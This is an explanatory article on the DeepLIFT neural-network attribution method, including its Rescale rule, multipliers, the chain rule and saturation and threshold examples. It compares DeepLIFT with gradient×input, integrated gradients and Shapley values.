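# DeepLIFT: multipliers, the Rescale rule and the RevealCancel rule

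## Attributing a network's output to its inputs

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) is a feature attribution method, which means it explains a particular output of a neural network by giving each input a number for its share in that output. For an image classifier, the numbers show which pixels raised the score for "dog" and which lowered it. DeepLIFT runs the network on the actual input and on a reference input, which stands for a neutral or default state, and traces the difference between the two outputs back to the differences between the two inputs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) applied the method to handwritten digits and simulated DNA.

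### How a network computes

A neural network consists of many small units, its neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function $f$ to the total:

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b, \qquad a = f(z).$$

The total $z$ is the neuron's pre-activation and the result $a$ is its activation. A common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Another is the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. The nonlinearity makes attribution hard. Without it, the network would reduce to one weighted sum, and we could read each input's share off the weights.

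*Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy network that sorts pictures of animals. Three of its neurons respond to paws, a head of hair and a pair of legs, and for one picture their activations are 0.17, 0.76 and 0.98. The "human" neuron in the next layer has weights 0.2, 10 and 12.7 for these inputs and a bias of −9. Its pre-activation is 0.17 × 0.2 + 0.76 × 10 + 0.98 × 12.7 − 9 = 11.08, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The "dog" neuron has weights 18, 0.05 and 0.05 and a bias of −5, so its pre-activation is about −1.85 and its activation is zero. The notes print slightly different totals because some of the weights are mixed up in their sums.

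Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The forward pass computes these activations in order, from the input to the output.

The backward pass runs in the opposite direction and computes derivatives. The derivative of the output with respect to one input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the inputs. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives an example with two steps, $z = 3x + 1$ followed by $L = z^2$. At $x = 1$, the forward pass gives $z = 4$ and $L = 16$. The backward pass starts from $L$. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $z$ is $2z = 8$, the derivative of $z$ with respect to $x$ is 3, and the chain rule multiplies them to give 24, the derivative of $L$ with respect to $x$.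 At $x = 1.01$, $L$ is about 16.24, an increase of about 24 × 0.01, which confirms the result. Attribution methods use the backward pass to find how the output depends on each input, while training uses it to find how an error depends on each weight.

An input usually reaches the output by several paths. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the derivative as a sum over these paths. Each path contributes the product of the weights and nonlinearity slopes along it. For example, an input $x$ might feed two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - x)$, which feed an output $y = h_1 + 4h_2$. A ReLU has slope 1 when its pre-activation is positive and 0 when it is negative. At $x = 1$ both neurons are active, so the path through $h_1$ contributes 2 × 1 × 1 = 2,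 the path through $h_2$ contributes −1 × 1 × 4 = −4, and the derivative is −2. The Rescale rule, the simpler of DeepLIFT's two rules for nonlinear units, keeps the weights and paths and replaces only the slopes.

### Two readings of the question

A user who asks for an attribution wants to know which features mattered and by how much, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put it. That question has two readings, and they can rank the same inputs in opposite order. Ancona and colleagues show this with a linear model that predicts the capital an investor will have in ten years from two investments:

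$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

Suppose the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 dollars into the second. One way to attribute the output is to measure how it reacts to a tiny change in each input. This is the gradient, which is 1.05 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$. It helps in deciding where to put the next dollar, since an extra dollar adds almost ten times as much in the second investment. The other way is to measure how much each investment contributed to the final 115,000 dollars, compared with investing nothing, which explains where the money came from. The first contributed 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 dollars and the second 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 dollars. The paper prints 1,000 for the last figure, but this is an error, since it also gives the total as 115,000.

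The second reading always involves a comparison. The reference in this example is "investing nothing", and a different reference changes the answer even in this simple model. If we instead compare the investor with someone who put 95,000 dollars into the first investment and nothing into the second, the first input accounts for only 1.05 × 5,000 = 5,250 dollars of the difference. The second still accounts for 10,000 dollars, so the ranking reverses again.

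Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that when people assign blame, they too implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. A pixel always has some value, so someone has to choose an input to represent the cause's absence. For object recognition, they suggest an all-black image. They call this input the baseline, as does much of the later literature. In the DeepLIFT paper, it is called the "reference".

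In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) draw the same distinction for a network that detects cars. Sensitivity to small changes answers "what makes this image more/less a car?", whereas the more basic question is "what makes this image a car?" Shrikumar and colleagues regard the lack of a reference as a limitation of plain gradients, which describe the output's behaviour only at the given input, not over a range of inputs. This limitation does not matter for some purposes. Ancona and colleagues give the example of adversarial inputs, where an attacker makes the smallest edit that will upset the output and so cares only about inputs very close to the original.

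Papers use "local" and "global" inconsistently. Ancona and colleagues call an attribution "local" if it measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, and "global" if it compares the input with a reference. Sarpong and Commey call any explanation of a single prediction "local", which covers both kinds. DeepLIFT is therefore global in one paper and local in the other, so "reference-based" is the safer description.

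### Gradient×input, integrated gradients and the Shapley value

Write $F(x)$ for the network's output on the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and $x^0$ for the reference. The superscript is a label, not a power. The cheapest of the methods that DeepLIFT competes with is gradient×input, which gives input $i$ the score

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient × input takes one forward and one backward pass, and in the investment model it gives attributions of exactly 105,000 and 10,000. Its formula contains no explicit reference, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that multiplying by $x_i$ amounts to using an input of all zeros as the reference.

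Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, looks at the gradient all the way from the reference to the input:

$$(x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves along the straight line from $x^0$ to $x$. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the input's difference-from-reference. In practice, a program averages the gradient at many points on the line, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

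This extra work guarantees that the scores of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x^0)$, the difference between the output and its value on the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and Shrikumar and colleagues call it summation-to-delta. Gradient×input doesn't generally have this property, but it does in a linear model with a zero reference, because the gradient is the same everywhere.

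The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In attribution the inputs are the players. Start from the reference, switch the inputs one at a time to their actual values, and note how much the output changes at each switch. An input's Shapley value is the change it causes, averaged over all the orders in which the switching could happen. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ inputs, and $F(S)$ as shorthand for the output when the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their reference values, the formula is

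$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before input $i$. With two inputs there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[F(x_1, x_2^0) - F(x_1^0, x_2^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(x_1, x_2) - F(x_1^0, x_2)\big],$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[F(x_1^0, x_2) - F(x_1^0, x_2^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(x_1, x_2) - F(x_1, x_2^0)\big].$$

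In each line, the first bracket is the effect of changing one input while the other is still at its reference, and the second bracket is the effect of changing it after the other has changed. Adding the two lines cancels the mixed terms and leaves $F(x_1, x_2) - F(x_1^0, x_2^0)$, so Shapley values also satisfy summation-to-delta.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, picture the two-input case as a rectangle with the reference and the actual input at opposite corners. The Shapley value averages the changes in output along the edges, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal. The two methods give identical scores for a model that is a sum of separate functions of each input, or a plain product of the inputs. They differ on an interaction term that Feng and colleagues also examine, $F = x_1x_2^2$. With a reference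 of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. Neither input has any effect while the other is at zero, so whichever changes second gets credit for the whole increase, and the Shapley values are ½ and ½. Along the diagonal, the slope with respect to $x_2$ is always twice the slope with respect to $x_1$, so integrated gradients gives ⅓ to $x_1$ and ⅔ to $x_2$. Both pairs add up to 1, as summation-to-delta requires, but that property does not determine how the total is divided between the inputs.

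The choice of reference can matter more than the choice of formula. Sarpong and Commey take $F = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give ½ to each input. If the reference is (1, 0) instead, integrated gradients gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ differs from its reference.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing a total among players that distributes all of it, treats interchangeable players equally, gives nothing to a player who never makes a difference, and gives each player the sum of their shares when two games are combined. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, caution that this uniqueness holds only after one has chosen how to represent an absent input. One option, which they call Baseline Shapley, is to set it to its reference value, as above. Another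 is to average the model's output over all the data that match the inputs already present. Averaging can give credit to an input that the model ignores. In their example, a model with inputs $x$ and $y$ computes $y^2$, and $x = 5$ occurs in the data only together with $y = 5$. Knowing that $x = 5$ therefore determines $y$, so averaging gives the two inputs equal credit at that point, while Baseline Shapley gives $x$ zero.

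The other difficulty is that exact Shapley values for $n$ inputs require the output for all $2^n$ subsets, a computation that Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features if each pixel counts as one.

### The two DeepLIFT papers

DeepLIFT is designed to compute attributions relative to a reference input with roughly as much computation as a gradient. After forward passes on the input and the reference, a single backward pass produces the scores for every input. Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside, Anna Shcherbina and Anshul Kundaje described the first version in a 2016 preprint, to which Ancona and colleagues also trace gradient×input. That version had a single rule for ReLU-like units, now called Rescale. It was a response to two situations where gradients give poor attributions: saturation, where a unit has reached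 a flat stretch of its curve, and thresholds, where a unit switches on abruptly.

Later in 2016, Lundberg and Lee connected the preprint to game theory in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*. They observed that DeepLIFT's scores are Shapley values for a linearized version of the network. Shrikumar and colleagues took up the connection in their 2017 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which describes DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of the Shapley values. The paper also added a second rule, RevealCancel, which splits the change in a neuron's pre-activation into a positive and a negative part and applies the two-player formula to them.

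## A saturated network: differences, multipliers, the chain rule and Rescale

Saturation is one of the two problems that led to DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate it in their 2017 paper with a network of two inputs, one ReLU and one output:

$$z = 1 - i_1 - i_2, \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z), \qquad y = 1 - h.$$

As long as neither input is negative, $y$ equals $i_1 + i_2$ until that sum reaches 1, and it stays at 1 however much further the inputs rise. When each input is either 0 or 1, the network computes a logical "or":

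| $i_1$ | $i_2$ | $z$ | $h$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Let the reference be (0, 0) and the actual input (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1, and only the two inputs can account for the rise.

### Why gradients and deletions both give zero

The gradient multiplies the slopes along the path from an input to the output. The pre-activation $z$ falls by 1 for each unit of $i_1$, the ReLU has slope 0 because its pre-activation is −1, and $y$ falls by 1 for each unit of $h$:

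$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial i_1} = (-1) \times 0 \times (-1) = 0.$$

The same holds for $i_2$, and gradient×input also gives zero for both inputs because it multiplies each zero gradient by 1. At the reference, the ReLU is active and the derivative with respect to each input is 1. Using those derivatives instead would attribute a total of 2 to the inputs, twice the actual rise in the output.

Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass, also gives zero. The signal reaching the ReLU from the output is −1, so the method discards it. A positive signal would also be blocked, because the ReLU is off at the actual input. Sundararajan and colleagues criticise guided backpropagation for this dependence on the actual input, which can give a feature zero attribution even though the output responds to it at the reference.

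Another family of methods deletes part of the input and measures the effect on the output. Researchers have done this by covering patches of an image or mutating single letters of a DNA sequence. In the saturated network, setting either input back to 0 leaves the output at 1, as the middle rows of the table show, so each input appears to have no effect. Deleting both at once would reveal their joint effect, but trying every group of inputs takes as much computation as finding exact Shapley values, and even deleting inputs one at a time requires a forward pass for each.

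Both calculations are correct. At (1, 1), the output doesn't change if either input changes slightly or if one input is removed. But neither calculation explains why the output is 1 instead of 0.

### Differences from the reference

DeepLIFT starts with two forward passes, one on the reference input and one on the actual input. The user chooses only the reference input, which determines every other neuron's reference activation. If a neuron computes $x = f(a_1, a_2, \dots)$, its reference activation is $x^0 = f(a_1^0, a_2^0, \dots)$. The neuron's difference-from-reference is its actual activation minus its reference activation, $\Delta x = x - x^0$. Differences for pre-activations are computed the same way.

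| Quantity | On the reference (0, 0) | On the input (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $i_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $z$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $y$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU is off at the actual input, so its slope there is zero, but its activation still differs from its reference activation by −1. DeepLIFT passes this difference back to the inputs.

Let $t$ be the neuron whose output we want to explain, and let $C(x, t)$ be the contribution score of $x$, the part of $\Delta t$ that we credit to $x$. The scores must satisfy summation-to-delta:

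$$\sum_i C(x_i, t) = \Delta t.$$

Shrikumar and colleagues require summation-to-delta for any set of neurons $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that is necessary and sufficient to compute $t$. In the saturated network, the two inputs form such a set, and so does $h$ on its own. The set of $i_1$, $i_2$ and $h$ does not qualify, because $h$ already carries everything the inputs contribute, so adding all three scores would count the same change twice. Summation-to-delta therefore holds separately at each layer. For the rise in $y$, $h$ gets a score of 1, and the scores of $i_1$ and $i_2$ also have to add up to 1.

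To carry credit from layer to layer, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. The multiplier of $x$ for $t$ is the contribution score per unit of change in $x$:

$$m(x, t) = \frac{C(x, t)}{\Delta x}.$$

It resembles a derivative, but it covers the whole step from the reference to the actual input instead of a tiny change.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

The rules for single operations give the multipliers between a neuron and its immediate inputs. For a weighted sum $s = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, subtracting the reference value from the actual value gives

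$$\Delta s = \Big(b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big) - \Big(b + \sum_i w_i x_i^0\Big) = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta x_i.$$

The bias cancels, and each input has its own term. The Linear rule uses that term as the contribution score, so $C(x_i, s) = w_i\,\Delta x_i$ and the multiplier is the weight $w_i$. The 2017 paper also sorts the terms by sign, which matters only with RevealCancel. In the saturated network, each input contributes −1 to the change of −2 in $z$. The step from $h$ to $y$ is also a weighted sum, with weight −1 and bias 1.

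The Rescale rule covers nonlinear functions of a single input, such as ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh. For $h = f(z)$, only $z$ can account for the change in $h$, so summation-to-delta requires $C(z, h) = \Delta h$ and the multiplier is

$$m(z, h) = \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta z} = \frac{-1}{-2} = \frac12.$$

On a graph of the ReLU, this is the slope of the line from the reference point (1, 1) to the actual point (−1, 0). It is also the average slope of the ReLU between them, since the slope is 1 over half of the interval and 0 over the other half.

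We can now multiply along the path from $i_1$ to $y$:

$$m(i_1, y) = (-1) \times \tfrac12 \times (-1) = \tfrac12, \qquad C(i_1, y) = \tfrac12 \times 1 = \tfrac12.$$

The path from $i_2$ gives the same result. Each input gets a score of ½, and the scores add up to the rise of 1 in the output.

In section 3.5.2 of the 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues write that the multiplier from $h$ to $y$ is −1 "even though" the derivative of $y$ with respect to $h$ is zero. This is a mistake, because $y = 1 - h$ and the derivative is therefore also −1. An earlier passage correctly calls it negative. The derivative of $h$ with respect to its pre-activation $z$ is the one that is zero, and Rescale replaces it with a multiplier of ½.

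The gap between slope and multiplier can be just as large in a sigmoid unit, which never becomes completely flat. If the pre-activation goes from 0 to 10, the activation rises from 0.5 to 0.99995. The slope at 10 is about 0.000045, while the Rescale multiplier is 0.49995 / 10, or about 0.05, which is over a thousand times larger.

At (1, 1), integrated gradients and the Shapley value also give ½ to each input. At (2, 1), $\Delta z = -3$ and $\Delta h = -1$, so the multiplier of the ReLU is ⅓ and Rescale gives ⅔ to $i_1$ and ⅓ to $i_2$. Integrated gradients gives the same scores, as it does whenever a single nonlinear unit receives a weighted sum of the inputs, because the unit's average slope along the straight line from the reference to the input is then $\Delta h / \Delta z$. The Shapley values are still ½ and ½, because either input alone would have brought the output to 1. Rescale gives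 $i_1$ more credit because it is larger, although raising it from 1 to 2 doesn't change the output. Either division is defensible, and both add up to 1.

The (1, 1) case also illustrates Lundberg and Lee's observation about linearized networks. Rescale in effect replaces the ReLU with the straight line through its values at the reference and at the input, $h = 1 + \tfrac12(z - 1)$. The network then becomes $y = \tfrac12 i_1 + \tfrac12 i_2$, and the scores are the Shapley values of this linear formula. The line depends on the input, so at (2, 1) the formula becomes $y = \tfrac13 i_1 + \tfrac13 i_2$.

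Scores can also be negative. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, the preprint that introduced DeepLIFT, describe a network whose output falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when both inputs go from 0 to −1. A ReLU that has activation 2 on the reference switches off, so both derivatives are zero. One network that fits their numbers is

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 + 2), \qquad t = 0.1 + 0.2h.$$

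The pre-activation goes from 2 to −1 and $h$ goes from 2 to 0, so the Rescale multiplier is $(-2)/(-3) = 2/3$. The multiplier of $x_1$ is 1 × 2/3 × 0.2, or about 0.133, and the multiplier of $x_2$ is twice that. Multiplying each by its input difference of −1 gives scores of about −0.133 and −0.267, which are one third and two thirds of the output's change of −0.4. A negative score means that the input lowered the output relative to its reference value.

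### Why redundant inputs share the credit

Now let the actual input to the saturated network be (1, 0). The pre-activation goes from 1 to 0, a difference of −1, and $h$ again falls from 1 to 0. The Rescale multiplier is now 1, so each input has a multiplier of (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 1. The first input gets a score of 1, and the second gets 0 because it equals its reference value.

Switching $i_2$ on as well therefore halves the score of $i_1$, from 1 to ½, even though neither $i_1$ nor the output has changed. The score halves because the change in the pre-activation doubles while the total to be divided stays at 1. If the network had ten such inputs, all equal to 1, each would get 0.1.

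The authors' software repository, kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, advises users to find unimportant inputs by looking for scores near zero, and warns that a negative score does not mean an input is unimportant. However, a score near zero can come from a weak input or from a strong one with many substitutes. In a network with a thousand interchangeable inputs, each would score 0.001, although together they account for the whole output. To find out whether $i_1$ alone would have been enough, one has to run the network on (1, 0).

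### The chain rule for multipliers

The saturated network has only one hidden neuron, so each input has only one path to the output. In a larger network, DeepLIFT adds up the products over all the paths. If inputs $x_i$ feed hidden neurons $h_j$, which feed a target $t$, the chain rule for multipliers is

$$m(x_i, t) = \sum_j m(x_i, h_j)\, m(h_j, t).$$

The formula has the same form as the chain rule for gradients, as Ancona and colleagues point out.

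Take the network from the first section with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - x)$ and $y = h_1 + 4h_2$. Let the reference be $x = 0$ and the actual input $x = 5$. The first hidden neuron goes from 0 to 10 and so does its pre-activation, so the ReLU has a multiplier of 1. In the second, the pre-activation falls from 3 to −2 and the activation from 3 to 0, which gives a multiplier of $-3/{-5} = 0.6$. The multiplier of $x$ is

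$$m(x, y) = 2 \times 1 \times 1 + (-1) \times 0.6 \times 4 = -0.4,$$

and its score is −0.4 × 5 = −2. The output has indeed fallen by 2, from 12 to 10. The derivative at $x = 5$ misses the path through the second neuron, which is now off. It equals 2, so gradient×input reports a contribution of +10 to an output that went down.

The chain rule preserves summation-to-delta in general. Suppose the property holds for each hidden neuron with respect to the inputs, and for the target with respect to the hidden neurons. Then

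$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_i C(x_i, t) &= \sum_i \Delta x_i \sum_j m(x_i, h_j)\, m(h_j, t) \\
&= \sum_j m(h_j, t) \sum_i m(x_i, h_j)\,\Delta x_i \\
&= \sum_j m(h_j, t)\,\Delta h_j \\
&= \Delta t.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line applies the chain rule and the second changes the order of the sums. The inner sum in the second line is the total contribution of the inputs to $h_j$, which is $\Delta h_j$ by assumption. The last step uses the property for the target. In a deeper network, the same argument applies one layer at a time, from the output back to the inputs.

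The proof shows that the chain rule is consistent with summation-to-delta, which is all Shrikumar and colleagues assert in the 2017 paper. It doesn't show that summation-to-delta implies the chain rule, since summation-to-delta fixes only the sum of the scores. In the saturated network at (1, 1), the scores 1 and 0 would satisfy it, and so would 5 and −4.

The chain rule is thus a further choice, and the 2016 preprint states it as one. It lists a separate requirement called linear composition:

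$$C(x, t) = \sum_j \frac{C(x, h_j)}{\Delta h_j}\, C(h_j, t).$$

In this formula, a neuron inherits credit in proportion to its share of each change that it helped to produce. If $x$ supplied a fifth of the change in $h_j$, it receives a fifth of the credit that $h_j$ has earned. Writing each score as a multiplier times a difference gives

$$m(x, t)\,\Delta x = \sum_j \frac{m(x, h_j)\,\Delta x}{\Delta h_j}\; m(h_j, t)\,\Delta h_j.$$

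Cancelling $\Delta h_j$ on the right and $\Delta x$ on both sides gives the chain rule. The substantive assumption in Rescale is that the inputs of $z$ divide the change in $h$ in the same proportions as the change in $z$. At (2, 1), this gives $i_1$ twice as much of the change in $h$ as $i_2$. The ratio $\Delta h/\Delta z$ itself leaves no room for choice, since the ReLU has only one input.

### When the difference is close to zero

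The Rescale multiplier is a quotient, and a computer can't evaluate it reliably when $\Delta z$ is tiny. As the pre-activation approaches its reference value, both differences shrink to zero and their quotient approaches the derivative of $f$ at the reference, wherever that derivative exists. For example, when a sigmoid's pre-activation goes from 0 to 0.001, the quotient matches the derivative at 0, which is 0.25, to six decimal places. DeepLIFT therefore uses the derivative when $\Delta z$ is too small.

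Meta's *Source code for captum.attr._core.deep_lift*, which implements the Rescale rule in the Captum library, makes the switch when the difference in a unit's input is smaller than $10^{-10}$. Users can change this threshold to suit the numerical precision of their model.

The derivative also matters when a unit's inputs differ from their reference values but their effects cancel. On the input (0.5, −0.5), the saturated network has the same pre-activation as on the reference, $z = 1$, so the quotient would be 0/0. The derivative of the ReLU there is 1, so the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to zero, as summation-to-delta requires. A multiplier of 0 would also satisfy this requirement, but it would give both inputs a score of zero and hide their opposing effects.

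### The backward pass

With these rules, the whole computation goes as follows.

1. Run the network on the reference and store all pre-activations and activations.
2. Run it on the actual input and subtract the stored values to get every difference-from-reference.
3. Choose the target neuron. Give it a multiplier of 1, and give the other neurons in its layer 0.
4. Move backward through the network. At a nonlinear unit, multiply the incoming multiplier by $\Delta h/\Delta z$, or by the derivative if $\Delta z$ is too small. At a weighted sum, multiply by the weight of each connection, and add up the results wherever one neuron feeds several others.
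5. On reaching the inputs, multiply each multiplier by the input's difference-from-reference.

These three passes are enough for any number of inputs. Deleting the pixels of a 10,000-pixel image one at a time would take 10,001 forward passes, including one for the intact image. If many images share a reference, step 1 is needed only once. Explaining another class for the same image takes a new backward pass but no new forward passes. Meta's code combines steps 1 and 2 by putting the input and the reference in one batch.

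The backward pass also computes multipliers for every hidden neuron, so a program can stop early and report scores for an intermediate layer. kundajelab recommends trying this for some computer vision tasks, where a higher layer's scores may be more useful than those of individual pixels.

Summation-to-delta lets users check the result. Many implementations run the ordinary gradient code and override the derivative at each nonlinear operation. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* explains that they usually identify these operations from a fixed list, so any nonlinear layer missing from the list, custom or built-in, keeps its ordinary derivative and makes the attributions wrong. If this happened to the ReLU in the saturated network, both inputs would score 0, and the error would show because the scores would add up to 0 while the output rose by 1. Captum can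 return this discrepancy along with the scores. A discrepancy of zero is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because many wrong divisions also add up to the right total.

### Saturation at the output

Classifiers often end in a sigmoid, which turns a pre-activation, called the logit, into a probability between 0 and 1. Let $o = \sigma(y)$ with $y = x_1 + x_2$, and let both inputs be 0 on the reference, so $o$ is 0.5 there. The output can rise by at most 0.5, and summation-to-delta limits the total credit to the same amount.

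Shrikumar and colleagues compare two inputs to this network:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Probability $o$ | Scores for $o$ | Scores for the logit $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | about 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 50 and 0 |
| 100 | 100 | about 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 100 and 100 |

The contribution of $x_1$ to the logit doubles, while its contribution to the probability halves. Section 3.6 of the 2017 paper also mistakenly describes the output in the second case as "still very close to 0", when it is very close to 1. In the 2016 preprint's version of the example, $x_1$ is 100 in both cases, so the fall from 0.5 to 0.25 comes entirely from the change in $x_2$.

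The saturated network divides credit in the same way, but here the division is easy to avoid. The sigmoid is the last operation, so one can explain the logit instead of the sigmoid's output. The score of $x_1$ is then 100 whether or not $x_2$ is present. In the saturated network, the flat stretch lies in a hidden unit, so no choice of output target removes it.

kundajelab recommends logits for all sigmoid and softmax outputs. For a regression model that ends in a weighted sum, the output itself serves as the target. The price of explaining logits is that the scores no longer add up to a change in probability. A rise in the logit from 5 to 10 is as large as one from 0 to 5, but it moves the probability only from 0.993 to 0.99995, whereas the other moves it from 0.5 to 0.993. Someone who cares about the probability may find a large logit score misleading in its turn.

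A classifier with more than two classes usually ends in a softmax, which turns one logit per class into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{y_k}}.$$

Adding the same number to all $n$ logits leaves every probability unchanged, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator. An input that raises all the logits equally therefore has no effect on the prediction, yet it gets a positive score for every class. To remove this common part, Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the input's mean contribution over the classes:

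$$C'(x, y_c) = C(x, y_c) - \frac1n \sum_{k=1}^{n} C(x, y_k).$$

An input that contributes 5 to each of three logits gets adjusted scores of 0, 0 and 0, and one that contributes 7, 4 and 1 gets 3, 0 and −3. The adjusted scores of all the inputs for class $c$ add up to the change in that class's logit minus the average change over all the logits. With two classes, this is half the change in the difference between class $c$'s logit and the other logit.

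The adjustment makes each score depend on the full set of classes. If the model distinguishes dogs, cats and trucks, an input's score for "dog" also reflects the input's effect on the "truck" logit. To compare dogs with cats directly, one can subtract the "cat" scores from the "dog" scores, which cancels the common part without any adjustment.

Computing the mean directly takes one backward pass for each class, which becomes expensive with a thousand classes. The 2016 preprint gives a shortcut that changes the weights instead. From each weight that leads from a neuron $x$ in the last hidden layer to a logit, subtract the mean of that neuron's weights to all the logits:

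$$\bar w_{x,c} = w_{x,c} - \frac1n \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_{x,k}.$$

This lowers all the logits by the same amount, so the model's predictions don't change. Because the multipliers of a weighted sum are its weights, one backward pass through the modified layer then gives the adjusted scores for the chosen class.

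## A neuron with a threshold: sudden jumps in scores and credit given to biases

Thresholds are the other problem that Rescale was designed to solve. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate it with a single ReLU that has a bias of −10:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10).$$

The output stays at 0 until $x$ reaches 10, then rises by 1 for each unit of $x$. Let the reference be $x = 0$, where the output is also 0. We can calculate the credit that gradient×input assigns to the bias by treating the bias as another input and multiplying it by the derivative of the output with respect to the bias.

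| $x$ | $y$ | Gradient×input: $x$ | Gradient×input: bias | Rescale multiplier | Rescale: $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 10.01 | −10 | about 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | −10 | 1/6 | 2 |

At exactly $x = 10$ the ReLU has a corner and no derivative, and software usually uses 0.

From $x = 10$ to $x = 10.01$, the output rises by 0.01, but the gradient×input score jumps from 0 to 10.01. Above the threshold, the score differs little between weak and strong activation. The output at 12 is 200 times the output at 10.01, while the score is only 20% higher. A trained network can show the same pattern, as a later section describes for weak matches to DNA motifs.

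The jump occurs because gradient×input extrapolates. Above the threshold, the neuron's output is $y = x - 10$. Gradient×input in effect extends this line back to $x = 0$, where it reaches −10, so for an input of $x = 12$ it gives a change of 12. The real output at $x = 0$ is 0, because the ReLU outputs 0 whenever $x$ is below 10. Rescale uses the real outputs at $x = 0$ and at the actual input. Its multiplier is $\Delta y/\Delta x = y/x$, so the score is $y$, which rises continuously from 0.

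Integrated gradients also gives a score of $y$ here if the integral is exact, but approximating it with a finite number of steps leaves small jumps in the score. If a program averages the gradient at the midpoints of ten equal intervals, the last midpoint lies at $0.95x$ and crosses the threshold when $x$ is about 10.53. The computed score then jumps from 0 to about 1.05, although the exact score is 0.53. More steps make the jump smaller.

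### What happens to the bias

The −10 in the table is an instance of a general identity. As long as every ReLU in a network stays on or stays off, the output is a linear function of the inputs plus a constant that comes from the biases $b_j$:

$$F(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial b_j}.$$

Gradient×input includes only the first sum. At $x = 12$ the two sums are 12 and −10, so a user who looks only at the input's score sees 12 units of credit for an output of 2.

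DeepLIFT never gives credit to a bias, because a bias cancels out of every difference-from-reference. The bias still affects the scores because it sets the threshold. With a bias of −5 instead of −10, the score at $x = 12$ would be 7.

Biases can also contribute to the output on the reference, which DeepLIFT does not explain. For $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 3)$ with reference 0, the output at $x = 2$ is 5. DeepLIFT gives $x$ a score of 2, and the remaining 3 is the reference output. A full account of the output has to include this amount separately.

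### Changing the reference

If the reference input for the threshold neuron is now $x = 20$, the reference output is 10. An actual input of 5 lowers the input by 15 and the output by 10. The multiplier is $(-10)/(-15) = 2/3$, and the score is $2/3 \times (-15) = -10$.

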